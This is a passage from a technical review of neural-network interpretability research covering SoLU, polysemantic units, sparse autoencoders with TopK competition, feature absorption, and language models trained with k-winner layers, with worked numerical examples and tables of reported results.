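The softmax does change what researchers see, because they rated the activations before LayerNorm. In the table, the first unit's activation is 8.6 times as large for the concentrated feature as for the spread-out one before LayerNorm, but 1.7 times as large after it. A rater could easily conclude that the unit represents only the concentrated feature, even though its output to the next layer still represents both.

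### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with units dominate the layer whenever they are present, and features spread across many units have a large effect only when no aligned feature is present.

If both features in the example are present, the pre-activations add up to (5, 1, −1, −1), and the output after LayerNorm is (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58). The difference between the second and third units, which reveals the spread-out feature, shrinks from 2 to 0.01. LayerNorm can't restore this difference because the concentrated feature sets the scale.

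To look for such features in real models, Elhage and colleagues collected text that activated units at many strengths, before and after LayerNorm. For units that seemed interpretable, many more examples didn't fit the apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before. One of the researchers then sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when the words described parts of the body. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm.

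This evidence is thin because it comes from one unit and one rater, who knew which examples came from which side of LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this could have biased the result, but thought the effect was so striking that it had to be real. Arithmetic alone also gives a reason to expect the effect. LayerNorm enlarges activations most on inputs where the whole layer is weak, so those inputs move up each unit's ranking whether or not later layers use the activations. The test therefore supports the claim that the layer passes on unrelated activity, but doesn't show that this activity carries useful features.

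Bagiński and colleagues used ablation to test this hypothesis in a public one-layer SoLU model. They looked for units that had weak activations but a large effect on the loss when switched off, and found no distinct group of them. This is a poor test for features spread over many units, because switching off one unit would remove only a small share of a feature. They also looked for tokens at which the MLP as a whole mattered but no single unit stood out. LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations at those tokens any more than at random ones, which is better evidence against the hypothesis. But they recommended repeating the experiments on a broader set of prompts.

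LayerNorm may instead have restored performance by correcting the scale of the activations and making training easier, which is why Elhage and colleagues originally added it. In the translation experiments described earlier, LayerNorm also repaired a softmax layer, apparently because the layer's output had been too small. Replacing LayerNorm with multiplication by a fixed constant could separate the two explanations. This would restore the average scale but leave spread-out features as weak as before relative to concentrated ones. If performance still recovered, superposition would not be needed to explain the recovery.

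Elhage and colleagues called the recovery circumstantial evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues read it as a sign that constraining a single layer may not remove a network's incentive to compress features. They also saw it as a reason to try constraints on the whole network, such as limiting the number of weights.

Even if the two-tier hypothesis is right, it is unclear which features get their own units. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an online discussion of the study, raised this question, and its author would have trusted SoLU more if the most common or important features were the ones that got their own units. One commenter objected more broadly that researchers look for methods that make models seem interpretable with almost no loss of performance, and so may end up selecting methods too weak to detect what remains hidden in the models.

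Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before. But they warned that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

### Other ways out

Weak activations are only one place where a feature could survive competition. The table lists the main possibilities and a test for each.

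| Where a feature could survive | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Weak activations | Set all the weak activations to zero together, after any rescaling, and measure the loss |
| Combinations of winners | Check whether probes that read several units detect the feature much better than probes that read one |
| Layers without competition | Probe those layers for the feature |
| Attention | Switch off attention components, singly and in groups, and see which abilities suffer |
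| The residual stream | Block the path around the competing layer and see whether the ability disappears |

Each test needs a comparison with a similar model that has no competition, because ordinary networks store features in these places too. Without this comparison, a positive result would show where a feature is stored, but not that competition moved it there.

Gurnee and colleagues found that ordinary language models rely heavily on combinations of polysemantic units in their early layers. Judging by the models' weights, the first quarter of the MLP layers seem to use much more superposition than the rest. Broader features, such as text being Python code, seemed to have dedicated units, mostly in the middle layers. SoLU also helped Elhage and colleagues most in early layers, so those layers are a good place to look for features that it hid.

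Attention can use superposition too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes preliminary experiments with one-layer toy transformers that learned rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". This rule conflicts with one that predicts E if A appeared earlier and the current token is D. An attention head, one of the parallel units of attention, can attend to A from both B and D, but it retrieves the same information each time, so it makes both C and E more likely. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the networks spread each rule over at least two heads. This shows that a feature can be hard to find in any single head, but the experiments didn't test whether competition in an MLP pushes features into attention.

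The residual stream can also make units falsely appear to be in superposition. One toy network seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 units, and its loss was lower than it could have achieved by computing just 50 of them. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to the residual stream, which mixed the inputs and, in effect, added the same mixture to the target outputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

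Some features may not survive at all, which would fit the stitching results of Brown and colleagues.

### Why a single active unit can have two meanings

Bricken and colleagues tried to remove superposition by making activations sparser during training, in the extreme case allowing only one unit to be active at a time. They had expected each unit to have one meaning and the model to perform much worse, which would still have been useful for research. The method eliminated superposition, but many units remained polysemantic. They explained why, but gave no figures for these experiments.

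Suppose contexts A and B are equally common, and each is always followed by its own token. Without a particular unit's contribution, the model gives the correct token a probability p of 1 in 1,000, so its loss, −ln p, is 6.9 nats. The unit is either on or off, and it can raise the correct token's probability in one context or both.

| What activates the unit | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
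|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 6.9 | 3.45 |
| A and B, giving each token a probability of 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The unit with two meanings reduces the loss much more, because a rough prediction in two contexts helps more than a perfect prediction in one. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 saves 6.2 nats, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 saves only another 0.69. If one context is more common, a shared unit that predicts the two tokens in proportion to their frequency still gives a lower loss, unless the other context is at least 370 times rarer.

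In an example from Bricken and colleagues, one unit represents four equally common features that never occur together. The loss is about 0.8 nats if the unit responds to one feature and 0.7 if it responds to two. The loss is lower with two because, when the unit is off, that rules out two features instead of one.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats a layer's units as limited capacity to be divided among features. Sharing a unit is worthwhile when capacity has diminishing returns, so that the first part of a unit's capacity helps a feature more than the last. This tends to happen when features are rare and similar in importance.

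The definition of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires that a decoder be able to recover each feature. The shared unit in the table does not meet this definition, because nothing in the layer distinguishes A from B. Rumelhart and Zipser's single-winner network from the 1980s had a similar unit that responded to two unconnected regions of a grid.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic. Their argument depends on units being scarce, since a layer with a separate unit for each context could predict both tokens perfectly. Units are scarce in practice because language has a vast number of rare contexts. Sharing a unit harms prediction even less if another part of the model can tell A from B, because the model can use that information to choose between the two tokens.

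The argument also depends on the loss function. Suppose the loss is squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other. A unit that fires only in context A has an error of 0 in A and 1 in B. A unit that outputs 0.5 for both tokens has an error of 0.5 in each context, so the two units have the same average error if A and B are equally common. If A is more common, the unit that fires only in A has the lower error. A separate dictionary that minimises squared error can therefore avoid this problem, even though the language model cannot.

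### When single-meaning units cost little

Some toy networks can have units with one meaning without performing worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained networks with a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units to recover them, using squared error as the loss. Each feature was present 1/64 of the time, so about eight were present at once. To test the units, the researchers presented each feature alone and counted a unit as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

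Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest learning rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one monosemantic unit.

The monosemantic units had negative biases, which act as a threshold that keeps a unit inactive when its input is weak. Such weak input is probably interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases at around −1, low enough that no unit was active, and let them decay towards zero until the units began to respond and learn. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with no noticeable increase in loss.

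About 65 units remained polysemantic. Their number stayed close to the number of inputs, with 33 such units for 32 inputs and 130 for 128. Jermyn and colleagues could explain what these units did as a group. The units slightly increased the output for each feature in proportion to its strength, which made the network's estimates more accurate.

ReLU units don't compete, so these networks became monosemantic without competition. A penalty on activity makes units compete during training. At its best setting, it gave similar results, but too strong a penalty hurt performance. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but those networks behaved so differently that the team stopped without clear results.

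The cost of starting with negative biases depended on the number of hidden units:

| Hidden units, for 512 features | Loss compared with networks whose biases started near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Features also had to be rare for units to be monosemantic. Monosemantic units started to become less common when about 16 features were present at once, and almost none were left at 128. On a harder task, calculating absolute values, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but negative starting biases didn't reliably produce them without a higher learning rate or a slower decay of the biases.

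Wider layers need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but even modest reductions increased the loss so much that fully connected layers performed better for the same amount of computation. A language model would need much more extra computation, since it may have far more features than units. Language models also train on −ln p rather than squared error, so the results may not carry over even with enough units.

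Extra units don't guarantee that each unit represents only one feature in toy networks either. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that two features can end up on the same unit by accident. Their network started with random weights, and a penalty on activity made the units compete for each feature. The largest weight for a feature grew and the others shrank to zero, so the feature usually settled on the unit that started with the strongest connection to it. Two features could share a unit if it started with the strongest connection to both.

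With n features and m units, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same unit. When two features start on the same unit, their weights have opposite signs about half the time. They then don't interfere with each other, so training leaves them together. This predicts about n²/(4m) shared units. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and experiments in this range fitted the formula fairly well. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 units, 64 times the number of features.

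In this network, competition concentrates each feature on one unit, but if two features land on the same unit by accident, it also keeps them there. Sharing a unit never caused confusion, because no training example contained two features at once and the hidden units could have negative activations. The sign of the activation therefore showed which of the two features was present.

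## Competition moved into a separate dictionary (2023–2025)

After SoLU, many interpretability researchers left the language model unchanged and instead made units compete in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the finished model's activations. The model therefore loses no ability. The number of winners is also easy to vary in an SAE, so SAEs provide the best-studied evidence of how competition affects what units mean.

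### The k-winner rule again

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and a group led by Hoagy Cunningham trained SAEs on small language models, using ReLU and a penalty on total activity. The entries (the SAE's units) therefore competed only during training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with the k-winners rule. For an activation vector x from the residual stream, their SAE computes

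z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

and training minimises the squared error |x − x̂|². Here b is a learned offset, z contains the entries' activations, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one entry adds to the reconstruction x̂. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this is the k-sparse autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey tried on handwritten digits in 2013. The main differences are that encoding and decoding have separate weights, and that there are far more entries than numbers in x.

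Dropping the penalty also means that winning entries can keep their full strength. Suppose an entry should have an activation of 4, and let z be the activation it actually gets. With a penalty of λ per unit of activation, training minimises (4 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 4 − λ/2, so the entry is always too weak. With TopK, z can reach 4.

Dead units became a problem again, and without countermeasures, up to 90% of the entries stopped activating. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead entries to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% were dead.

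TopK entries were also easier to describe than ReLU entries at similar sparsity. Descriptions built automatically from word patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a TopK entry's activations as of a ReLU entry's, and were only slightly less precise. But many randomly chosen activations, especially in the GPT-4 SAE, didn't fit a single meaning.

### The cost of using the reconstruction

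The model becomes less capable only if the reconstruction replaces its original activations. When Gao and colleagues made this replacement at one layer of GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Such a model would be about a third of GPT-4's size if training compute grows with the square of model size, which is roughly true when developers increase parameters and data together. SoLU models without the extra LayerNorm did better, performing like ordinary models 50–70% of their size, even though SoLU affected every MLP layer.

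By an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. This near-perfect score can hide a substantial drop in performance, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so severely. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, for example, a recovery of 98.2% would still leave the loss 0.18 nats too high. Under the illustrative scaling law given earlier, a billion-parameter model would then perform like one 58% smaller.

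Researchers can avoid the loss in performance by adding the reconstruction error back to the dictionary's output. The model then works normally, but some of the information it uses is in the error, which no dictionary entry explains.

### How a specific entry absorbs a general one

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified a way for competition to distort an entry that seems to have one clear meaning. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two perpendicular directions, S and W, each of length 1. The activation for "short" is then S + W. Absorption happens as follows:

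1. With a separate entry for each feature, the SAE needs two winners to rebuild S + W.
2. If the "short" entry adds S + W instead of just W, it can rebuild the activation alone.
3. The "starts with S" entry must now be silent on "short", or the reconstruction would contain S twice. Its incoming weights change from S to S − W, which gives it a pre-activation of 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" and still 1 on other words that start with S.
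4. The reconstruction is as accurate as before, and the SAE has saved a winner that it can use for something else.

Chanin and colleagues proved that if one feature implies another, absorption always lowers the loss of an SAE with an activity penalty. In their toy example, the general feature was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, only alongside the general one. Absorption reduced the average total activity of the two entries from 0.30 to 0.25. A toy SAE with a winner rule and no penalty showed the same pattern.

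They found a real case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 entries, of which 59 were active on average. Entry 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", while entry 1085 did. Entry 1085's direction was a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as entry 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much. Switching off entry 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other entry. After they removed the S component from its direction, switching it off made little difference.

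The researchers found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. In most of these SAEs, each entry had its own threshold, so entries competed only during training, but they also found absorption in TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

This problem is easy to miss because the errors are words on which entry 6510 fails to activate, and every activation it does have, strong or weak, may still be on a word starting with S. Someone who used such an entry to monitor a model for deception, for example, could miss the cases of deception that have their own entries.

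### Nested dictionaries

As a remedy, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 entries must rebuild the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If the smallest dictionary has no room for a "short" entry, its "starts with S" entry has to fire on that word, because no other entry in that dictionary can supply the "starts with S" direction.

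The table compares this method with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of winners across a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token. Both SAEs averaged 40 active entries.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

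Training took about 50% longer. The small drop in accuracy is expected, since absorption had helped the SAE rebuild activations with fewer entries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* and confirmed that better reconstruction did not reliably mean better performance on other tests. Absorption got worse with every method as dictionaries grew, but only slightly with Matryoshka training.

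### Too few winners

Absorption leaves the reconstruction intact, but if k is too small, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct inputs more accurately than the right one. Suppose k = 1, so only one entry can be active. Features A and B, each of strength 1, are usually absent, but half of the inputs that contain at least one of them contain both. The table gives the squared error for a correct dictionary and for one whose entries mix the two features.

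| Input | Correct entries: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Mixed entries: (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.36 |
| B only | 0 | 0.36 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The correct dictionary loses a whole feature whenever both are present, while the mixed one represents both fairly well with a single winner.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with artificial data containing 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. The SAE learned the true features exactly when it had an average of 11 winners. With five, every entry was a mixture of features, but the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. In a smaller test, an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it during training when it was allowed 1.8 winners on average and needed two.

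Entries also mix features that rarely occur together, with opposite signs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an entry for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter. This could also explain why steering a model by turning up a single entry often works poorly.

Too many winners also caused mixing, but many entries remained correct. SAEs that started with 20 winners and ended with 11 recovered the true features, while those that started with two and ended with 11 did not fully recover them.

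No one knows the correct k for a real model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probes that read a few entries worked best when about 200 entries were active, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active. But Karvonen and colleagues found that fewer active entries often made an SAE easier for people to interpret, and recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also found that Matryoshka training often lost its advantage above 200 active entries. A single k may not suit every entry either, since at 750 winners some of the Gemma entries seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

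### Comparisons with random entries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether the usual tests distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They started with artificial activations, each a vector of 100 numbers made by summing about 20 of 3,200 features, and gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of winners.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, Matryoshka and an SAE with learned thresholds recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did best because a strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is encouraging for hard competition,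 but the features were independent of one another, so the test created no incentive for absorption.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which each entry's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
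| Probing with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted entries were far from random, so these results are less damaging than they look. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restricted SAEs were also free to learn when each entry should fire.

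Stricter baselines did worse on most tests. An SAE with completely fixed random output directions explained 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing. In an SAE with fixed random input weights, only about 30% of entries had descriptions that predicted their activity with over 70% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). But on probing, the SAE with fixed output directions matched the trained one at 0.70 when 225 entries were active. With over 73,000 entries to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

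Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. Matryoshka training predates their study and addresses absorption, but it doesn't answer their critique, since it also failed to recover most of the artificial features.

### Splitting units without competition

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid reconstruction error. It takes the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. It groups inputs for which these contributions are similar, then splits the unit's incoming weights into one subunit per group. Weights that matter mainly to one group go to its subunit, and the subunits share the rest equally.

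For example, a unit might respond to both dogs and violins, with weights of 2 from a unit for fur, 2 from a unit for strings and 1 from a unit for brightness.

| Fur, strings, brightness | Original unit (2, 2, 1) | Dog subunit (2, 0, 0.5) | Violin subunit (0, 2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The subunits always add up to the original pre-activation, so the network's predictions can't change. Bağcı and colleagues report that, across several image models including DINOv2, the subunits were about as monosemantic as the units from the best existing methods, or more so. In their comparison, the other methods generally became less faithful to the original network as their units became more monosemantic.

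The lack of any loss follows from the algebra, so it isn't evidence that the network can work with separate meanings. Later layers still receive the sum, in which dogs and violins are mixed. The method also can't separate meanings that reach a unit through the same earlier units. It finds its groups from the strongest activations, so it may miss meanings that appear only in weak ones.

### Moving the rule into a model

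Some of the problems with SAEs should carry over to a language model with TopK in its own layers. An MLP sums its winners' output directions just as an SAE does, so if a "short" unit also supplied the "starts with S" direction, the MLP would need one fewer winner too. A small k should still favour units that mix features which often occur together, and units that never win would still get no gradient.

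Other differences make SAEs a favourable case for competition. An SAE can have millions of entries for one layer, far more than the number of units in an MLP. It also trains on squared error, whereas next-token loss more strongly favours using one unit in several contexts. Researchers can measure exactly how much an SAE's active entries leave out by comparing its output with the original activations. A TopK layer inside the model has no original activations to compare with, and the model can move features into attention or the residual stream instead.

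However, a model trained with TopK can learn different features to suit its k, while an SAE has to represent those the model already has. The rest of the network can also adapt during training, whereas GPT-4's later layers had never trained on reconstructions. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a model would lose if trained with TopK from the start.

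## Language models that keep only the k strongest units (2025–2026)

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models with the k-winners rule in their own layers. One of the two main interpretability studies applied the rule to each layer's output, and the other applied it to the hidden units of each MLP. Units became more selective in both studies, but the models had to be much wider than ordinary ones to predict text equally well.

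### Competition in each layer's output

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8, 16 or 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The residual stream held 1,024 or 2,048 numbers per token, and the largest model had about a billion parameters. All but the last two layers kept the 64 largest entries of their output and set the rest to zero. The hidden units inside the MLPs did not compete.

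The winner rule compares individual entries of the residual stream, which gives the stream a privileged basis and in effect turns its entries into units. Each entry also remains the same unit from layer to layer, because every layer adds to the same stream. For example, entry 894 responded selectively to the token "work" only in the lower layers early in training, but in nearly all layers later.

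The published equations don't show whether the rule applies before or after a layer's output is added to the residual stream. If it applies after, each token carries at most 64 non-zero values from one layer to the next. If it applies before, each layer can add 64 new non-zero values, or up to 1,408 over 22 layers, and the stream is no longer sparse.

The rule introduced competition gradually, multiplying the losing pre-activations by a factor that fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. With two winners, pre-activations of (3, 2, 1.5, 0.2) become (3, 2, 0.75, 0.1) when the factor is 0.5, and (3, 2, 0, 0) when it reaches 0. Losing units therefore keep learning early in training, which may help prevent dead units.

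Takahashi and colleagues found that leaving the last two layers ordinary greatly reduced perplexity (e to the power of the loss, so lower is better). In an 8-layer model with a width of 1,024, perplexity was 19.40 when every layer kept only its k strongest units, 17.06 when the last layer was ordinary and 16.13 when the last two were. The fully ordinary model reached 14.67.

### Selectivity and steering

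To measure how selective a unit is, Takahashi and colleagues calculated its average activation on each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and then the entropy of these averages. Entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers of the ordinary 24-layer model, 8 to 9 near its output, and between 6 and 7 in the competing layers of the TopK models. If these figures are in nats, a unit in the ordinary model's first layers was about as selective as one that responds equally to 12,000 tokens, and a unit in the competing layers was as selective as one that responds equally to between 400 and 1,100.

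A unit with low entropy can still have more than one meaning. One that responds equally to two unrelated words has an entropy of only 0.69. A second measure, semantic entropy, was meant to test whether the tokens that activate a unit are related in meaning. It compares the model's embeddings of each pair of tokens that strongly activate the unit, and measures how widely the similarities are spread. Semantic entropy also fell, from 4.3–4.4 to 3.0–3.7. But it doesn't measure how high the similarities are, so ten words that were all equally unrelated would get a very low score.

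The comparison also favours the TopK models, because the ordinary model's entries have no privileged basis. A comparison with ordinary MLP units or SAE entries would have been stricter. Takahashi and colleagues say their models are about as interpretable as SAEs, but they report no entropy results for SAEs.

They also tested whether units affect the output. They chose units with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand, and added a constant to one unit at every token while the model continued "Once upon a time,". Amplifying a "number" unit produced strings of number words, a "science" unit produced a story about scientists, and a "work" unit produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and an engine. These examples show that a single unit can push the text towards a concept, but not how often this works or whether the same units have other meanings.

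### The loss of ability

Takahashi and colleagues concluded that the rule does not materially degrade performance. Their own results for 24-layer models suggest otherwise:

| Test | Score from guessing | Ordinary, width 2,048 | TopK, width 2,048 | Ordinary, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | – | 9.33 | 11.63 | 11.76 |
| WikiText perplexity | – | 11.73 | 21.98 | 15.99 |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 64.1% | 32.6% | 56.3% |
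| HellaSwag | 25% | 37.5% | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 29.5% | 21.4% | 24.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 25.4% | 27.8% | 21.8% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| LAMBADA | Near 0% | 38.8% | 35.1% | 31.6% |

At a width of 2,048, the TopK rule increased the loss by 0.22 nats. Accuracy fell by almost half on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, the TopK model was barely better than guessing. Accuracy held up on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but the ordinary model was already close to guessing on these tests, so accuracy had little room to fall. LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, is better evidence that some ability survived.

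The TopK model had about the same validation perplexity as an ordinary model half as wide. Doubling the width multiplies the number of parameters by between two and four, depending on whether the MLPs' hidden layers grow too. This comparison understates the TopK model's disadvantage, because the narrower ordinary model was still far better on ARC-Easy and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

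The gap also grew with depth, from about 0.09 nats with 8 layers to 0.22 to 0.24 with 24 layers, at both widths. This suggests the gap may be even wider in larger models, although all the models trained on the same amount of text, and longer training might change the result.

The limit on active units explained only a small part of the drop in performance. In the 8-layer model with a width of 1,024, increasing k from 64 to 512 allowed half the entries to be active but reduced perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81. About four-fifths of the gap in loss remained. Another part of the design may be responsible, such as an activation function that removes negative values.

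In a Japanese version of the study, *TopK Language Models* (高橋, 稲葉 and colleagues, 2026), the same team compared an ordinary model with a TopK model three times as wide. With 24 layers, the TopK model had a lower loss (2.25 nats against 2.47), and its average accuracy was only 1.3 points lower. But on ARC-Easy it scored 47.1%, against 57.4% for the ordinary model. Extra width can therefore more than offset TopK's effect on loss without restoring accuracy on every task.

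### Competition between MLP units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied the rule to the MLPs' hidden units instead. (Korznikov also led the study that compared SAEs with random entries.) Their models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP computes

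MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

The team trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths and five numbers of winners. The width M is the number of hidden units per layer divided by 256, and it ranged from 1 to 64. The number of winners K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. A model with unlimited winners is an ordinary ReLU network.

Dead units appeared in the widest models even though training reset rarely active units every 1,000 steps. At M = 64, 22.9% of units were dead with K = 8 and 15.7% with K = 16. Korznikov and colleagues therefore chose M = 32 and K = 8 for their main model, in which 3.5% of units were dead. That model has 8,192 units per layer, and at most eight are active for each token.

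As a test of the units, GPT-4o mini described each of 100 randomly chosen units based on the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the unit, as half of them did.

| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, M = 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Ordinary, M = 4 (same loss as the TopK model) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
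| Ordinary, M = 32 (same width as the TopK model) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| TopK, M = 32, K = 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the TopK units were about 3.5 times as far above chance as units in the ordinary model with the same loss. Width can't explain most of the gain, because the equally wide ordinary model scored only 0.667. This is stronger evidence that competition makes units more interpretable than the SoLU ratings, which relied on the strongest activations and included no such comparison for width.

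Weak activations still had little influence on the test, because the researchers sampled active passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the unit. If half of a unit's activations had a strength of 1 and the other half 0.1, only one in 11 of the active test passages would come from the weaker half.

Korznikov and colleagues also published examples at several activation strengths for 20 random units, and said that each unit activated on a specific concept. One unit responds to the moral of a story. It fires most strongly on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", and its weak activations also follow mentions of learning. Another fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:", but at a tenth of its peak strength it also fires on "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". Keeping only the eight largest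 activations can't rule out such cases, because a weak activation can still be among the eight.

The test could also miss absorption. If a unit for animals did not activate on "dog" because another unit activated instead, the animal unit would still pass unless one of the test passages where it was inactive happened to mention a dog.

### Small circuits

A circuit is a group of units that work together to produce a particular behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits behind 16 predictions, each of which the model made with a probability above 80%. They switched off every MLP unit outside a candidate circuit and measured how much of the probability remained. The median prediction needed 12 units to keep 95% of it. One prediction did not reach that level even with 50 units.

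For example, after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven units were enough to preserve about 95% of this probability. Some responded to words in the prompt, one represented hunger, and units in later layers promoted verbs and the word "eat". Switching off these 11 units cut the probability to a fifth of what it was, while switching off 11 random units had almost no effect.

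Some circuits were less complete. Three units preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but switching them off still left 91% of it. Other parts of the model could evidently make the same prediction.

The study didn't extract circuits from an ordinary model for comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP units could control subject–verb agreement in an ordinary model, but the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. The TopK model's circuits are also small partly because of its design, since a prompt of ten tokens can activate at most 400 of its 40,960 units.

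### The price in width

The losses of the 35 models approximately followed the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width therefore lowers the loss by 2.6%, and halving the number of winners raises it by 1%. At M = 8, the formula predicts a loss of 1.472 with 64 winners and 1.519 with eight. To reach 1.472 with eight winners, the network must be 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, times as wide. Korznikov and colleagues saw this as a sign that highly sparse models might not have to perform worse.

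The figure of 2.3 understates the extra width needed to match an ordinary model, because it starts from a model with 64 winners, which is already sparse. The main TopK model needed M = 32 to match the loss of an ordinary model with M = 4, so it had eight times as many units. The formula gives a similar answer if we treat all 1,024 units in each layer of the ordinary model as winners. Going from 1,024 winners to eight requires 128^(0.015/0.038), or about 6.8 times the width. Going from 1,024 to 64 alone requires about three times the width.

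The formula is also imprecise. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, whose actual loss was 1.466. This error is more than half the predicted effect of going from 64 winners to eight at that width.

How much computation the model needs depends on how it finds the k strongest units. The table compares one MLP layer from each of the two models with equal loss.

| | Ordinary, M = 4 | TopK, M = 32, K = 8 |
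|---|---|---|
| Units | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Weights | 524,288 | 4,194,304 |
| Multiplications per token, computing every pre-activation | 524,288 | 2,099,200 |
| Multiplications per token, if the winners were known | – | 4,096 |

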